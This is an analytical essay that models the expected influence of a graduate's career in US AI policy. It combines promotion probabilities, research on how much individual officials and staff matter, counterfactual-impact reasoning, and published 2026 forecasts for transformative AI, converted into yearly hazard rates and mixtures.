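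The ages of SES members suggest that political appointment can get someone to an influential rank a decade or more sooner, but getting appointed depends on which party holds the White House. The chance that someone holds such a post in a given year is roughly the chance that their party holds the presidency, times the chance that they get a post if it does, times the chance that they haven't already left. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 75%, the result is just under 4%.

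The White House has few political appointees, roughly 10% of its staff of around 2,000, according to 80,000 Hours. Donating to a candidate or working for one party early in a career can rule a person out of appointments under the other party. While their party is out of power, people can work at contractors such as RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the government.

Congress has the same problem on a two-year cycle. Democrats take control in January 2027 (Wagner, 2026, *Walkinshaw to push for federal pay raise in lame duck spending talks*). If the senator who offered the graduate a job is a Democrat, the graduate would arrive just as the party's committee staff moved into the majority. If the senator is a Republican, the graduate would be competing with experienced colleagues who had just lost majority posts. The payroll figures show that very few minority staff directors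 last long in the role. Some get the majority job when their party wins, so a short stay isn't always a career setback.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Getting a federal job has become harder overall. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. That is about one hire for every five departures, while the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had aimed for one for every four. Guidance from OPM (2025) now requires agencies to fit new career appointments into annual staffing plans that follow the administration's priorities. People who lost government jobs may also be competing for think tank posts, which would make those alternatives harder to get as well.

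Federal efforts to recruit young people could help them enter government sooner, but they don't speed up promotion afterward. MeriTalk reports that fewer than 9% of federal employees are under 30. Under the administration's hiring plan, agencies are to recruit more people early in their careers. An Office of Personnel Management rule that took effect in March 2026 gives agencies more flexibility in hiring college graduates, and a matching rule covers students. In October, 16 agencies took part in a virtual hiring fair for early-career staff.

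The cuts have probably slowed promotion to the top so far. The number of filled career SES posts fell by 28% in about a year, while the whole workforce of roughly 2.3 million shrank by about 11%. Unless agencies refill those posts, an employee's average chance of being in the career SES is about a fifth lower than before. More than 90% of the people who left went through voluntary programs or natural attrition, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Under President Trump, OPM Delivers a More Accountable and Effective Federal Workforce*. If many of them were close to retirement, the people below them may move up sooner into the vacancies. But the cuts would speed up promotion to the top only if hiring into senior posts recovered before hiring further down.

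The end of the time-in-grade requirement should slightly speed up promotion for people who already have the experience, but a new limit on high performance ratings works against that. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) reports that OPM limited high ratings to 40% of employees. Agencies can require a particular level of performance for promotion, so the cap may hold back good employees who fall just below the cutoff, while those above it stand out more.

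Other changes make it easier to lose a post. The government can dismiss people at will from career jobs in Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for policy-related roles (Holtzman Vogel, *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*). OPM can now remove employees across the government over suitability and conduct, with few ways to appeal (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings*). It has also taken over several types of appeal from an independent board (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

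These rules may speed up promotion for those who replace dismissed officials, but they shorten how long anyone can expect to stay. Suppose a mid-career policy official used to have a 10% chance of leaving each year and now has a 15% chance. Her expected stay falls from ten years to less than seven. If a new president removes many of the officials whom the previous one promoted, even fast risers may hold influential posts for only a few years.

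New AI offices probably speed up promotion a little, because a newcomer has fewer long-serving staff ahead of them. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models for the Commerce Department and took its present form in 2025. However, a new office is also easier for the next administration to reorganise or close.

### The chances in each year

The table below gives rough chances for someone like the graduate who accepts the Commerce job and can later move to Congress, leave and come back, or win a political appointment. Junior means GS-9 to GS-12 or the equivalent. Middle means GS-13 to GS-15, or a full policy portfolio in Congress. Senior means the SES, the post of committee staff director, or a political appointment with similar authority.

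| Rank | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 88% (guess) | 35% (guess) | 10% (guess) | 2% (guess) |
| Middle | 2% (partly data) | 41% (guess) | 47% (guess) | 29% (guess) |
| Senior | Under 1% (data) | 1% (guess) | 3% (guess) | 5% (partly data) |
| Not in government | 10% (guess) | 23% (guess) | 40% (guess) | 64% (guess) |

The bottom row assumes that 5% of people leave each year, after subtracting those who return. In 2025, about 14% of the workforce left. If that rate continued and nobody returned, 22% would still be in government after ten years, instead of 60%.

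The estimate for a middle rank after two years is only 2% because reaching GS-13 normally takes at least three years. The estimate for a senior rank in year 2 is based on the ages of SES members, almost none of whom are in their 20s. The 5% for a senior rank in year 20 combines about 2% for the career SES with a guess of 3% for committee posts and political appointments. The SES estimate is close to the 2018 thesis's finding that 1.7% of long-serving employees reached the SES. 80,000 Hours' assumption that 10% of entrants reach a senior role is compatible with 5% in year 20, because some of them will reach one later and others will already have left.

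The friend with no offers should multiply every government figure by the chance of getting in, which was 42% in the more cautious version of the search. The table also assumes promotions continue at roughly their past speed, but a government that came to see AI as urgent might promote its AI staff faster.

The graduate's chance of a senior post changes the most. She had assumed 25% in year 12, but the table suggests about 3.4%. With the same rank value of 10 and 44% chance that transformative AI has not arrived, the senior post adds 0.15 to that year's total instead of 1.1.

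## How much influence each rank carries

A senior post adds 0.15 to the graduate's total for year 12, but that figure depends on an invented rank value of 10. If the true value is 100, the post adds 1.5, more than her whole first year adds. If it is 3, the post adds less than 0.05.

Job titles and budgets don't measure counterfactual impact on AI decisions. A Senate-confirmed official at the Department of Agriculture outranks everyone who tests AI models for the Commerce Department, but may never take part in an important decision about AI.

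Three things determine a rank value: how important the AI decisions that reach the post are, how far the holder can move them, and how much of that movement a replacement would not have produced. Suppose that a senior official sees decisions ten times as important as a junior analyst does, and can move them three times as far. That makes the senior post worth 30 times as much. But suppose also that a replacement would have achieved 90% of the same effect in the senior post and 70% in the junior one. The remaining shares are 10% and 30%, so the rank value is:

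10 × 3 × (0.1 ÷ 0.3) = 10

These inputs are all invented, but they show how one post can have 30 times the authority of another and only ten times the counterfactual impact.

### Two growth assumptions

Published models of AI policy careers assume either that influence triples at each promotion or that it grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its entry-level value. Nobody fitted either assumption to data.

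If influence triples with each promotion, the gap between junior and senior officials depends on how many promotions are counted. Tripling at each of the five promotions from GS-9 to GS-15 would make a GS-15 official 243 times as influential as a new analyst. With only three ranks, junior, middle and senior, a senior official would be nine times as influential as a junior one.

Another assumption is that influence grows by 30% with each year served, regardless of rank. It is then 3.7 times its starting level after five years and 14 times after ten, and it reaches the cap of 100 during year 18. This roughly matches tripling with each promotion if promotions come about every 4.2 years, because influence growing at 30% a year takes that long to triple. But an analyst who stays at the same grade for two decades would reach 100 under annual growth and remain at 1 if influence rose only with promotion.

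Annual growth in influence makes sense as an average across careers, including those of people who never get far. But a model that uses it this way should not also multiply by the chance of promotion, because that would count the same risk twice.

### What individual officials change

When 80,000 Hours asked mid-level and senior federal employees whether they had ever made a large difference, most could give an example. Some had started programs worth tens of millions of dollars, and others had moved billions to something potentially more useful. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and people tend to remember their successes. The stories also don't show the ratio of influence between ranks, because they leave out junior staff.

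Economists have better evidence on whether it matters who holds a government job. They usually study officials who move between offices. If results improve wherever a particular person goes, that person is probably responsible.

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) applies this method to 16 million public purchases in Russia. Each Russian public body buys its own goods with the help of a procurement officer, and many officers work with several bodies. Officers and public bodies together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices for closely comparable goods, and individual officers accounted for about half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, the government would have spent about 12% less, saving roughly $10 billion a year.

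These officers carry out policy rather than make it, so their large effect is a reason to keep the gap between junior and senior rank values fairly small. Best and colleagues also found that a policy's effect depends on who carries it out. Russia sometimes paid winning bidders only 85% of their bid if their goods came from abroad. This rule cut prices by 12% among the least effective quarter of officials, but by only 0.7% among the most effective. Because the result depends on both the senior official who adopts such a rule and the junior one who applies it, no formula can divide the credit neatly between them.

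For managers, the closest evidence comes from Italy's social security agency. Fenizia (2020), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied 494 offices that process claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits. She measured each office's output per worker as managers rotated between sites. A manager one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84% of managers, if talent follows a bell curve) raised productivity by 10% without lowering the quality of the work. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a better manager took over.

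Fenizia did not compare managers with their workers, but her numbers allow a rough estimate. The agency employs about 30,000 people, or around 60 per office, so a 10% gain equals the work of six people. Suppose that a claims worker one standard deviation better than average gets through 20% more work. That worker adds 0.2 of a person's work and the manager adds six, so the ratio is 30. If good workers get through 50% more, the ratio is 12. In an office of ten people, it would be between 2 and 5. A manager's rank value therefore depends heavily on how many people they direct, and policy offices are often small.

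Influence does not seem to grow simply with the number of subordinates. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019) followed chief executives who moved between English public hospitals, which have about 4,500 employees each on average, from 2000 to 2013. Some executives consistently earned more than others, so employers apparently thought they were better. But when a hospital did unusually well on some measure under one chief executive, that executive's next hospital typically did not.

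This result is weaker evidence against high rank values than it first appears. A chief executive could add as much as Fenizia's good manager, the work of six people, but in an organisation of 4,500 that is only 0.13% of the total, far too small an effect to find in hospital data. The English study does cast doubt on the idea that a good leader improves a large organisation by the same percentage as a small one.

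Janke and colleagues suggest that the weak results may be partly due to the typically short tenures of the executives who moved. The same problem would affect political appointees, many of whom leave within 18 months. A model that gives every year in a senior post the same value probably overstates the value of the first year.

### What congressional staff change

Congressional staff have little formal authority and exert influence mostly through advice. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*. These staff turn what an office hears into a recommendation on how the member should vote. The researchers contacted every office in August 2016 and received 101 responses, a 9.6% response rate.

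The researchers asked these staff to estimate how many of their constituents supported five policies, and compared the answers with opinion polls. The estimates were poor on all five, and 91% of the staff underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Staff who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with other groups were less accurate, and so were those whose own views differed from their constituents'. In an experiment that let staff answer without revealing their individual responses, about 45% indicated that they had changed their mind about legislation after a group donated to their member's campaign.

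Senior staff can therefore give their member a distorted picture. The survey does not show how often this changes a vote, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues say they did not measure the effect of staff on policy. They cite a 2016 study by Montgomery and Nyhan, who found that members whose offices exchanged more senior staff behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict. This could be because staff carry their ideas with them, or because they move between offices that already agree.

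Lobbying revenue can be used to estimate what a staffer's connections are worth. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists kept their policy knowledge but lost a contact in power, and their revenue fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. An earlier paper, *“Revolving door” lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, 2010), also covered people who had worked for members of the House and estimated the average loss at $177,000 a year.

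The lobbying results suggest that the same job title can carry very different amounts of influence. An aide to the chair of a committee that handles AI probably has a higher rank value than someone with the same title who works for a new member on unrelated committees. The results compare politicians, so they don't provide a ratio between the rank values of a junior aide and a chief of staff. They also don't show that access changes laws. Draca (2012) acknowledges in *The revolving door* that the research has no direct evidence of what clients got for their money, though he doubts that they would pay so much for nothing.

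Contacts among staff also seem valuable. According to LegBranch's *Cashing In On Connections*, a lobbyist who knows 128 people still working in Congress can expect about $155,000 more in revenue than one who knows 70. Better-connected lobbyists may also be more capable, so contacts may not explain the whole difference. Still, people who leave government appear to keep some influence for a while, so a model that gives them a value of zero from the day they leave is slightly too pessimistic about a government career.

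### How much of this applies to AI policy

The studies of officials measure how well people perform tasks with an agreed goal, such as paying less for the same goods. In AI policy, people disagree about the goal. A manager who makes an export control office 10% more productive will help if the controls are wise and do harm if they are not.

The tasks are also much more repetitive than policy work. An Italian benefits office handles a steady stream of similar claims, so a good manager's effect shows up in every quarter's figures. An AI official might face two or three decisions in a career that matter more than all the others combined, and dozens of people may influence each one. Researchers therefore couldn't estimate that official's effect by following her from office to office.

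The finding that individuals can make a measurable difference even in jobs with little discretion probably does carry over. The managers Fenizia studied could rarely fire anyone and worked under a hiring freeze, yet they could still change results by 10%. Officials who draft rules on a new technology can probably change something too.

### Would someone else have done the same?

If the graduate turns down the Commerce job, someone else will take it. A sceptic can accept everything above about officials' power and still argue that her own impact would be close to zero, because that person would have done much the same work.

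The strength of this objection depends on how many good applicants there are. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that the employer always hires the best applicant. The best of ten applicants is on average 0.54 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, and the best of 100 is 0.36 ahead. If a standard deviation of ability adds 10% to an office's productivity, as it did for the Italian managers, hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up raises productivity by 5.4% with ten applicants and 3.6% with 100. Employers also make mistakes, and if their ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true ability, those gains fall by half.

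The gain from ability is therefore modest. The main reply to the sceptic is that applicants differ in more than general ability. In 2023, 80,000 Hours argued that very few people in the US government had relevant expertise and worked on advanced AI. If the runner-up for a post knows little about AI, the gap between them and the person hired may be several times larger than one estimated from a bell curve of general ability.

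Different priorities can widen it further. Suppose the graduate and the runner-up are equally able and would handle four decisions out of five the same way, but on the fifth she would give more weight to the risk of a catastrophe. If the five decisions are equally important and she is right about the fifth, 20% of the post's influence is counterfactual, even though the two would get the same performance reviews.

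A hospital reform in Chile shows how much the effect of replacing a leader depends on whether the new one is really different from the old one. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform that introduced competitive recruitment and higher pay for the heads of public hospitals. Hospital deaths fell by about 8% over the next three years. Before the reform, nearly all the heads were doctors, and many had no management training. The reform replaced some of the untrained heads with trained ones, and most of the improvement came from hospitals whose heads had management training. Changing the head had no effect by itself, and neither did reappointing the existing one under the new system.

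By analogy, the graduate should expect little counterfactual impact if she is one more capable generalist, and considerably more if she brings knowledge that the office lacks. She may lose some of that advantage as she rises, because members of Congress try to hire staff who share their priorities, as presidents do with appointees. Someone who wins such a post will often replace a person with similar views, so counterfactual impact may grow more slowly than authority.

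The objection applies to her alternatives as well. If she goes to Commerce, the think tank will hire someone else, who may do nearly as well. A fair comparison subtracts the replacement's contribution from either both jobs or neither. It should also allow for what the unsuccessful applicant does next. If the runner-up for the Commerce job does useful AI work elsewhere, the graduate has done a little extra good by taking the job.

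### When influence does harm

If talent has a linear effect, as Fenizia's estimate assumes, a manager one standard deviation below average lowers productivity by 10%. Anyone who performs worse than their likely replacement has a negative value, and a promotion makes it more negative.

Competent people can also do harm in AI policy. 80,000 Hours points out that even a mistaken belief that countries are racing to build AI could make them compete harder and take less care. An analyst could contribute to that by writing a memo that overestimates a rival's progress, and the clearer and more persuasive the memo is, the more harm it does.

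Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had rarely achieved something remarkably good. More often, they thought they had done good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm. This makes a government job more valuable for someone with good judgement, since spotting a bad idea is usually easier than getting a good one adopted. It also suggests that well-meaning officials propose harmful policies fairly often, and that the power to block them could also be used to block good policies.

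A model can include harm with three inputs. Let g be the good that an official does in a year if her influence points in the right direction, h the chance that it points in the wrong one, and k the size of the harm relative to g. The rank value is then:

g × [(1 − h) − k × h]

Suppose the good, g, is 20 and the harm is twice as large, because bad policies are hard to reverse. With a 20% chance of harm, the post has a rank value of 8. With a 40% chance, the value is −4, and she would do more good by staying out. The break-even chance of harm is one in three, and it falls to one in five if the harm is four times as large as the good.

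These chances probably rise with rank. A supervisor checks a junior analyst's memo, and several offices may comment on it before anyone acts. Fewer people can correct a senior official.

### Whether the decisions pass through government

Every rank in government loses value if companies make the important decisions about AI by themselves. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop about a related question. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system to pass a particular threshold. Their average estimate was 34%.

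The threshold was AI that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving AI algorithms and designs. This is not quite the same as transformative AI in Ord's sense, although it could quickly lead to it. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build the system first, by the end of 2035. The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model for its own use.

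| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A group of laboratories that the government coordinates | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government nationalises partway through | 4% |
| A company that the government legally compels to build the system | 3% |

The participants were very unsure, with 90% intervals that ran from 11% to 61% on average. The policy experts gave a higher average estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%). Past technologies gave mixed evidence. The government had led 78% of very large American projects in the organisers' data, but only 23% of notable AI developments. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave just 13% for a similar question about transformative AI.

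Multiplying every rank value by 0.34 would be a mistake. The strict definition excludes a government that regulates private developers, halts an unsafe project or takes over a system after a company has built it. It also excludes export controls, which the graduate would work on at Commerce. The chance that government matters in some way is therefore higher than 34%, at least under the workshop's assumptions. But a government-led project might not involve her. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, and the main civilian candidate they discussed was the Department of Energy.

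The forecast is most useful for weighting two situations. Suppose that an entry-level year is worth 1 in both, but a senior post is worth 30 if the government leads the project and 5 if it does not. With a 34% chance that the government leads, a senior post is worth 13.5 on average. At the ends of the participants' interval, it is worth 7.8 and 20.3.

The forecast also affects the choice between employers. If companies make the decisions alone, a job at an AI company becomes more valuable and a government job becomes less valuable. A think tank job might lose about as much value as the government job, because much of a think tank's work is meant to influence officials. So the forecast matters more in choosing between Commerce and an AI company than between Commerce and a think tank.

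Finally, the chance of a government-led project depends on the timeline. Four participants thought that the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had organised a project. If they are right, government ranks are worth less in scenarios where AI comes early, even for someone who already holds a senior post.

### Three sets of rank values

The evidence suggests a reasonable range of values but does not single out one set. The sets below are judgements and use the same three ranks as the table of career chances. The ratios between the values matter more than the individual numbers.

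| Set | Junior | Middle | Senior | Senior, if harm is as likely as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| High | 1 | 10 | 100 | −71 |

The low set suits someone who thinks junior staff shape decisions through their expertise and senior officials are tightly constrained or easy to replace. The middle set roughly triples influence at each of two promotions, and is near the lower end of the ratio of 12 to 30 estimated from the Italian offices. The high set uses the cap of 100 from the annual growth assumption, and fits the view that a few senior people will make the decisions that matter.

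The senior values already include a 10% chance of doing harm, with the harm twice as large as the good. The last column raises that chance to 50% and leaves everything else the same. This makes all the values negative, and the high set changes most. Someone who believes senior officials have enormous influence therefore has the most reason to ask whether their own judgement about AI is sound.

The middle ranks deserve as much attention as the senior ones. Before any discount for AI timelines, the graduate's 47% chance of holding a middle rank in year 10 adds 1.4 to that year's total with the middle set, while her 3% chance of holding a senior rank adds 0.3. Even with the high set, the middle ranks add more, 4.7 compared with 3 for the senior ranks.

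## The spread of forecasts for transformative AI

The model still has to multiply the graduate's total for year 10 by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then. She put that chance at 50%, but she made the number up. Published forecasts from 2026 would support anything from under 25% to over 80%.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. The term roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development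 by much.

The main evidence Lifland and colleagues used was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the runs of their forecasting model that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

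Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In mid-2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. In March 2026, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

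Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, according to Forethought. He gave the same median in a July podcast interview with Wiblin (2026). The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May.

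| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | – |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | – |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 (middle 50%) |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Early 2031 | 25% by autumn 2028 |
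| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 2029 to 2126 (middle 80%) |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | – |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (middle 50%) |

### Different events

Median forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 partly because they define AI differently. In mid-2026, the Metaculus median was September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for general AI, about three years later. To count as general AI, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same criteria as the Metaculus question.

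The largest gap must mostly reflect a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, rather than different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Lifland and colleagues require more ability, since their AI has to beat top experts, yet they think it may come more than 20 years sooner. The institute also requires that its AI be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and that most of the panel agree that it exists. These extra requirements could explain a few years of the gap, but not most of it.

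The experts' median of 2050 is also earlier than their answers imply overall, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying their probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The AI Futures forecasts need a similar correction for the chance of a slowdown. Someone who gives a 50% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays it past then, should put the overall chance at 40%.

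For a policy career, the relevant event is the one after which an official can no longer do much about how AI turns out. Ord chose his threshold, transformative AI, for this reason. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would not meet that standard, because officials could still restrict chip exports or order a company to stop. A model that sets influence to zero at that point would leave out what might be some of the most valuable months of the career.

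A very capable AI could transform the world quickly or slowly. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a new superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate who still lacks the experience to run a large company. He thinks it might need anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, a six-month delay puts the transformation at the start of 2028, and a ten-year delay puts it in 2037, close to Ord's median. Two people could therefore agree about when the AI researcher will arrive but disagree about whether someone entering government as a graduate has time to reach GS-15 before the transformation.

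AI could also transform the world before it meets a strict definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above, although their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The 35% figure is probably more useful for a career model because it estimates disruption directly.

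The graduate may keep some influence after the transformation. If she expects to keep a quarter of it, a year with a 50% survival probability is worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 62.5% of its full value, instead of 50%.

### From dates to yearly hazard rates

Forecasters usually publish a few quantiles, which are dates paired with the chance that AI arrives by then. To fill in the survival probabilities for the years between, a model needs a hazard rate. If the hazard rate is a constant h, then S(t) = (1 − h)^t, and a median of m years implies:

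h = 1 − 0.5^(1/m)

A 50% chance within 20 years works out at 3.4% a year, and a 50% chance within four years at 16% a year.

With more than one quantile, the same method gives an average hazard rate for each stretch between two dates, a and b:

h = 1 − [S(b) ÷ S(a)]^(1/(b − a))

In Greenblatt's forecast, the survival probability falls from 100% to 75% in the first two and a half years, a hazard rate of 11% a year, and from 75% to 50% in the next two and a half, a rate of 15% a year. The hazard rate rises, as it does in the graduate's distribution, even though the survival probability falls by 25 points in both periods.

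In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, had a median forecast of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought reports that he gave a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gave 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. The median falls in the next term, but someone hoping for a political appointment who planned only for that term would have had a 65% chance, on his forecast, of planning for the wrong one.

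| Forecast | Earliest stretch | Next stretch | Latest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 15% a year (to March 2028) | 14% (to November 2030) | 11% (to October 2036) |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 11% (to January 2029) | 15% (to January 2033) | 10% (to January 2037) |
| Ord | 3% (to 2029) | 6% (to 2038) | 2% (to 2126) |
| AI experts, without assuming AGI by 2100 | 2% (to 2039) | 3% (to 2050) | 3% (to 2065) |

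Kokotajlo's and Ord's hazard rates both rise to a peak and then fall. The shape matters as much as the median, as three invented distributions with the same median of ten years show:

| Shape | Formula for S(t) | Hazard rate in year 1 | In year 10 | In year 20 | S(5) | S(20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5^(t/10) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 71% | 25% |
| Rising | 0.5^((t/10)²) | 0.7% | 12% | 24% | 84% | 6% |
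| Peaked | 1 ÷ (1 + (t/10)²) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 80% | 20% |

A constant hazard rate fits the view that transformative AI depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time, so that ten years without one would not change the chance of one in the eleventh. A rising rate fits the view that progress is steadily approaching a known target. A peaked rate fits the view that present methods will probably work within a decade or so, and that if they don't, the problem is harder than it looked and investors may lose patience.

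The peaked curve matches the graduate's own survival probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% after 5, 10 and 20 years. If she switched to the rising curve, she would keep her median, but a post she reached in year 20 would lose more than two-thirds of its value.

### How broad the distribution should be

Ord argues that nobody should have a narrow distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Someone who is confident of the date to within a few years must think that equally informed people from other fields, with their own evidence, are very unlikely to be right. Even when Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil answered the same question in 2023, about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, their medians were far apart.

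Ord's second reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had an 80% interval more than 20 years wide in early 2026. Ord also looked at leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI compiled in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Even so, he thinks most governments should do more to prepare for AI that comes early.

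The reply is that disagreement matters less when one side has better evidence. Greenblatt accepts that experts disagree and that a distribution should cover a wide range. But he says that deferring to them makes his own distribution only slightly wider and later, because he finds the arguments for an early date good. On this view, a direct measurement of how fast AI research is accelerating should outweigh the opinion of someone who has not studied it. Greenblatt also thinks most people should focus on short timelines because work aimed at them has more leverage.

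Forecasts have moved earlier since Kokotajlo gave his split. At the time, he gave a 27% chance of expert-level AI by 2028. By November, he was one of the forecasters who gave a 35–65% chance of reaching a very similar threshold before the start of 2028, assuming no slowdown. His 28% estimate for the current presidential term is therefore out of date.

But the changes in these forecasts also support Ord. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines, and somewhat more confidence in them, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later they estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of reaching that level had been less than 4%. The miss is a reason both to expect AI sooner and to doubt that anyone's model can justify a narrow range. METR's estimate concerns one company, could be as low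 as 1.3, and has little bearing on how long AI would take if progress stalled.

Forecasts have also changed direction more than once. The median answer to Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the general AI question on Metaculus, was June 2033 in late October 2025 and had moved two and a half years earlier by mid-2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that only one moved his date earlier during 2025, while several moved theirs later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The graduate's preferred forecaster could easily change position twice before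 her second promotion.

The graduate can reasonably put more probability than Ord does on transformative AI arriving in the next few years, while still leaving substantial probability on much later dates. Evidence that AI progress is accelerating justifies a higher hazard rate now, but it would justify a low probability of late arrival only if it also ruled out a long stall or a political decision to stop.

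### Mixing forecasts

Someone who doesn't fully trust any one forecast can combine several in a mixture. Each forecast gets a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one to use, and the weights add up to 100%. The survival probability in each year is the weighted average of the forecasts' survival probabilities. Ord thinks a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's distributions would be reasonable.

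Averaging the dates gives a different and worse answer. Suppose that the graduate trusts two forecasts equally, one with a median of 4 years and one with a median of 20, and that both have constant hazard rates. The average of the medians is 12 years. The mixture's survival probability is:

S(t) = ½ × 0.5^(t/4) + ½ × 0.5^(t/20)

The combined forecast reaches 50% after about eight years. It gives a 63% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of year 5, whereas a single forecast with a median of 12 years and a constant hazard rate would give 75%. Someone who averages the dates would therefore underestimate the risk that AI arrives in her first few years in government.

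The mixture's hazard rate falls from almost 10% in the first year to about 6% in the tenth, although each forecast's own rate is constant. It falls because each year without AI is evidence against the early forecast. After ten years without AI, the graduate should lower that forecast's weight from 50% to 20%. Mixing the forecasts is another way to arrive at a late tail, and it doesn't depend on AI becoming harder to build.

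The table below applies the method to three of the published forecasts. It assumes a constant hazard rate between each forecast's quantiles and carries the last Metaculus rate forward after 2036.

| Chance that AI has not arrived | By the end of 2031 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 44% | 24% | 8% |
| Ord | 75% | 55% | 43% |
| AI experts | 91% | 83% | 66% |
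| Equal weights | 70% | 54% | 39% |
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1, in that order | 62% | 44% | 29% |
| The graduate's own distribution | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Her guess for ten years falls between the two mixtures, but her distribution gives too little probability to transformative AI arriving within five years or taking more than 20. The Metaculus row may overstate the early danger, because a general AI system could exist for some time before it transformed anything. A careful user would move that forecast to later dates before adding it to a mixture.

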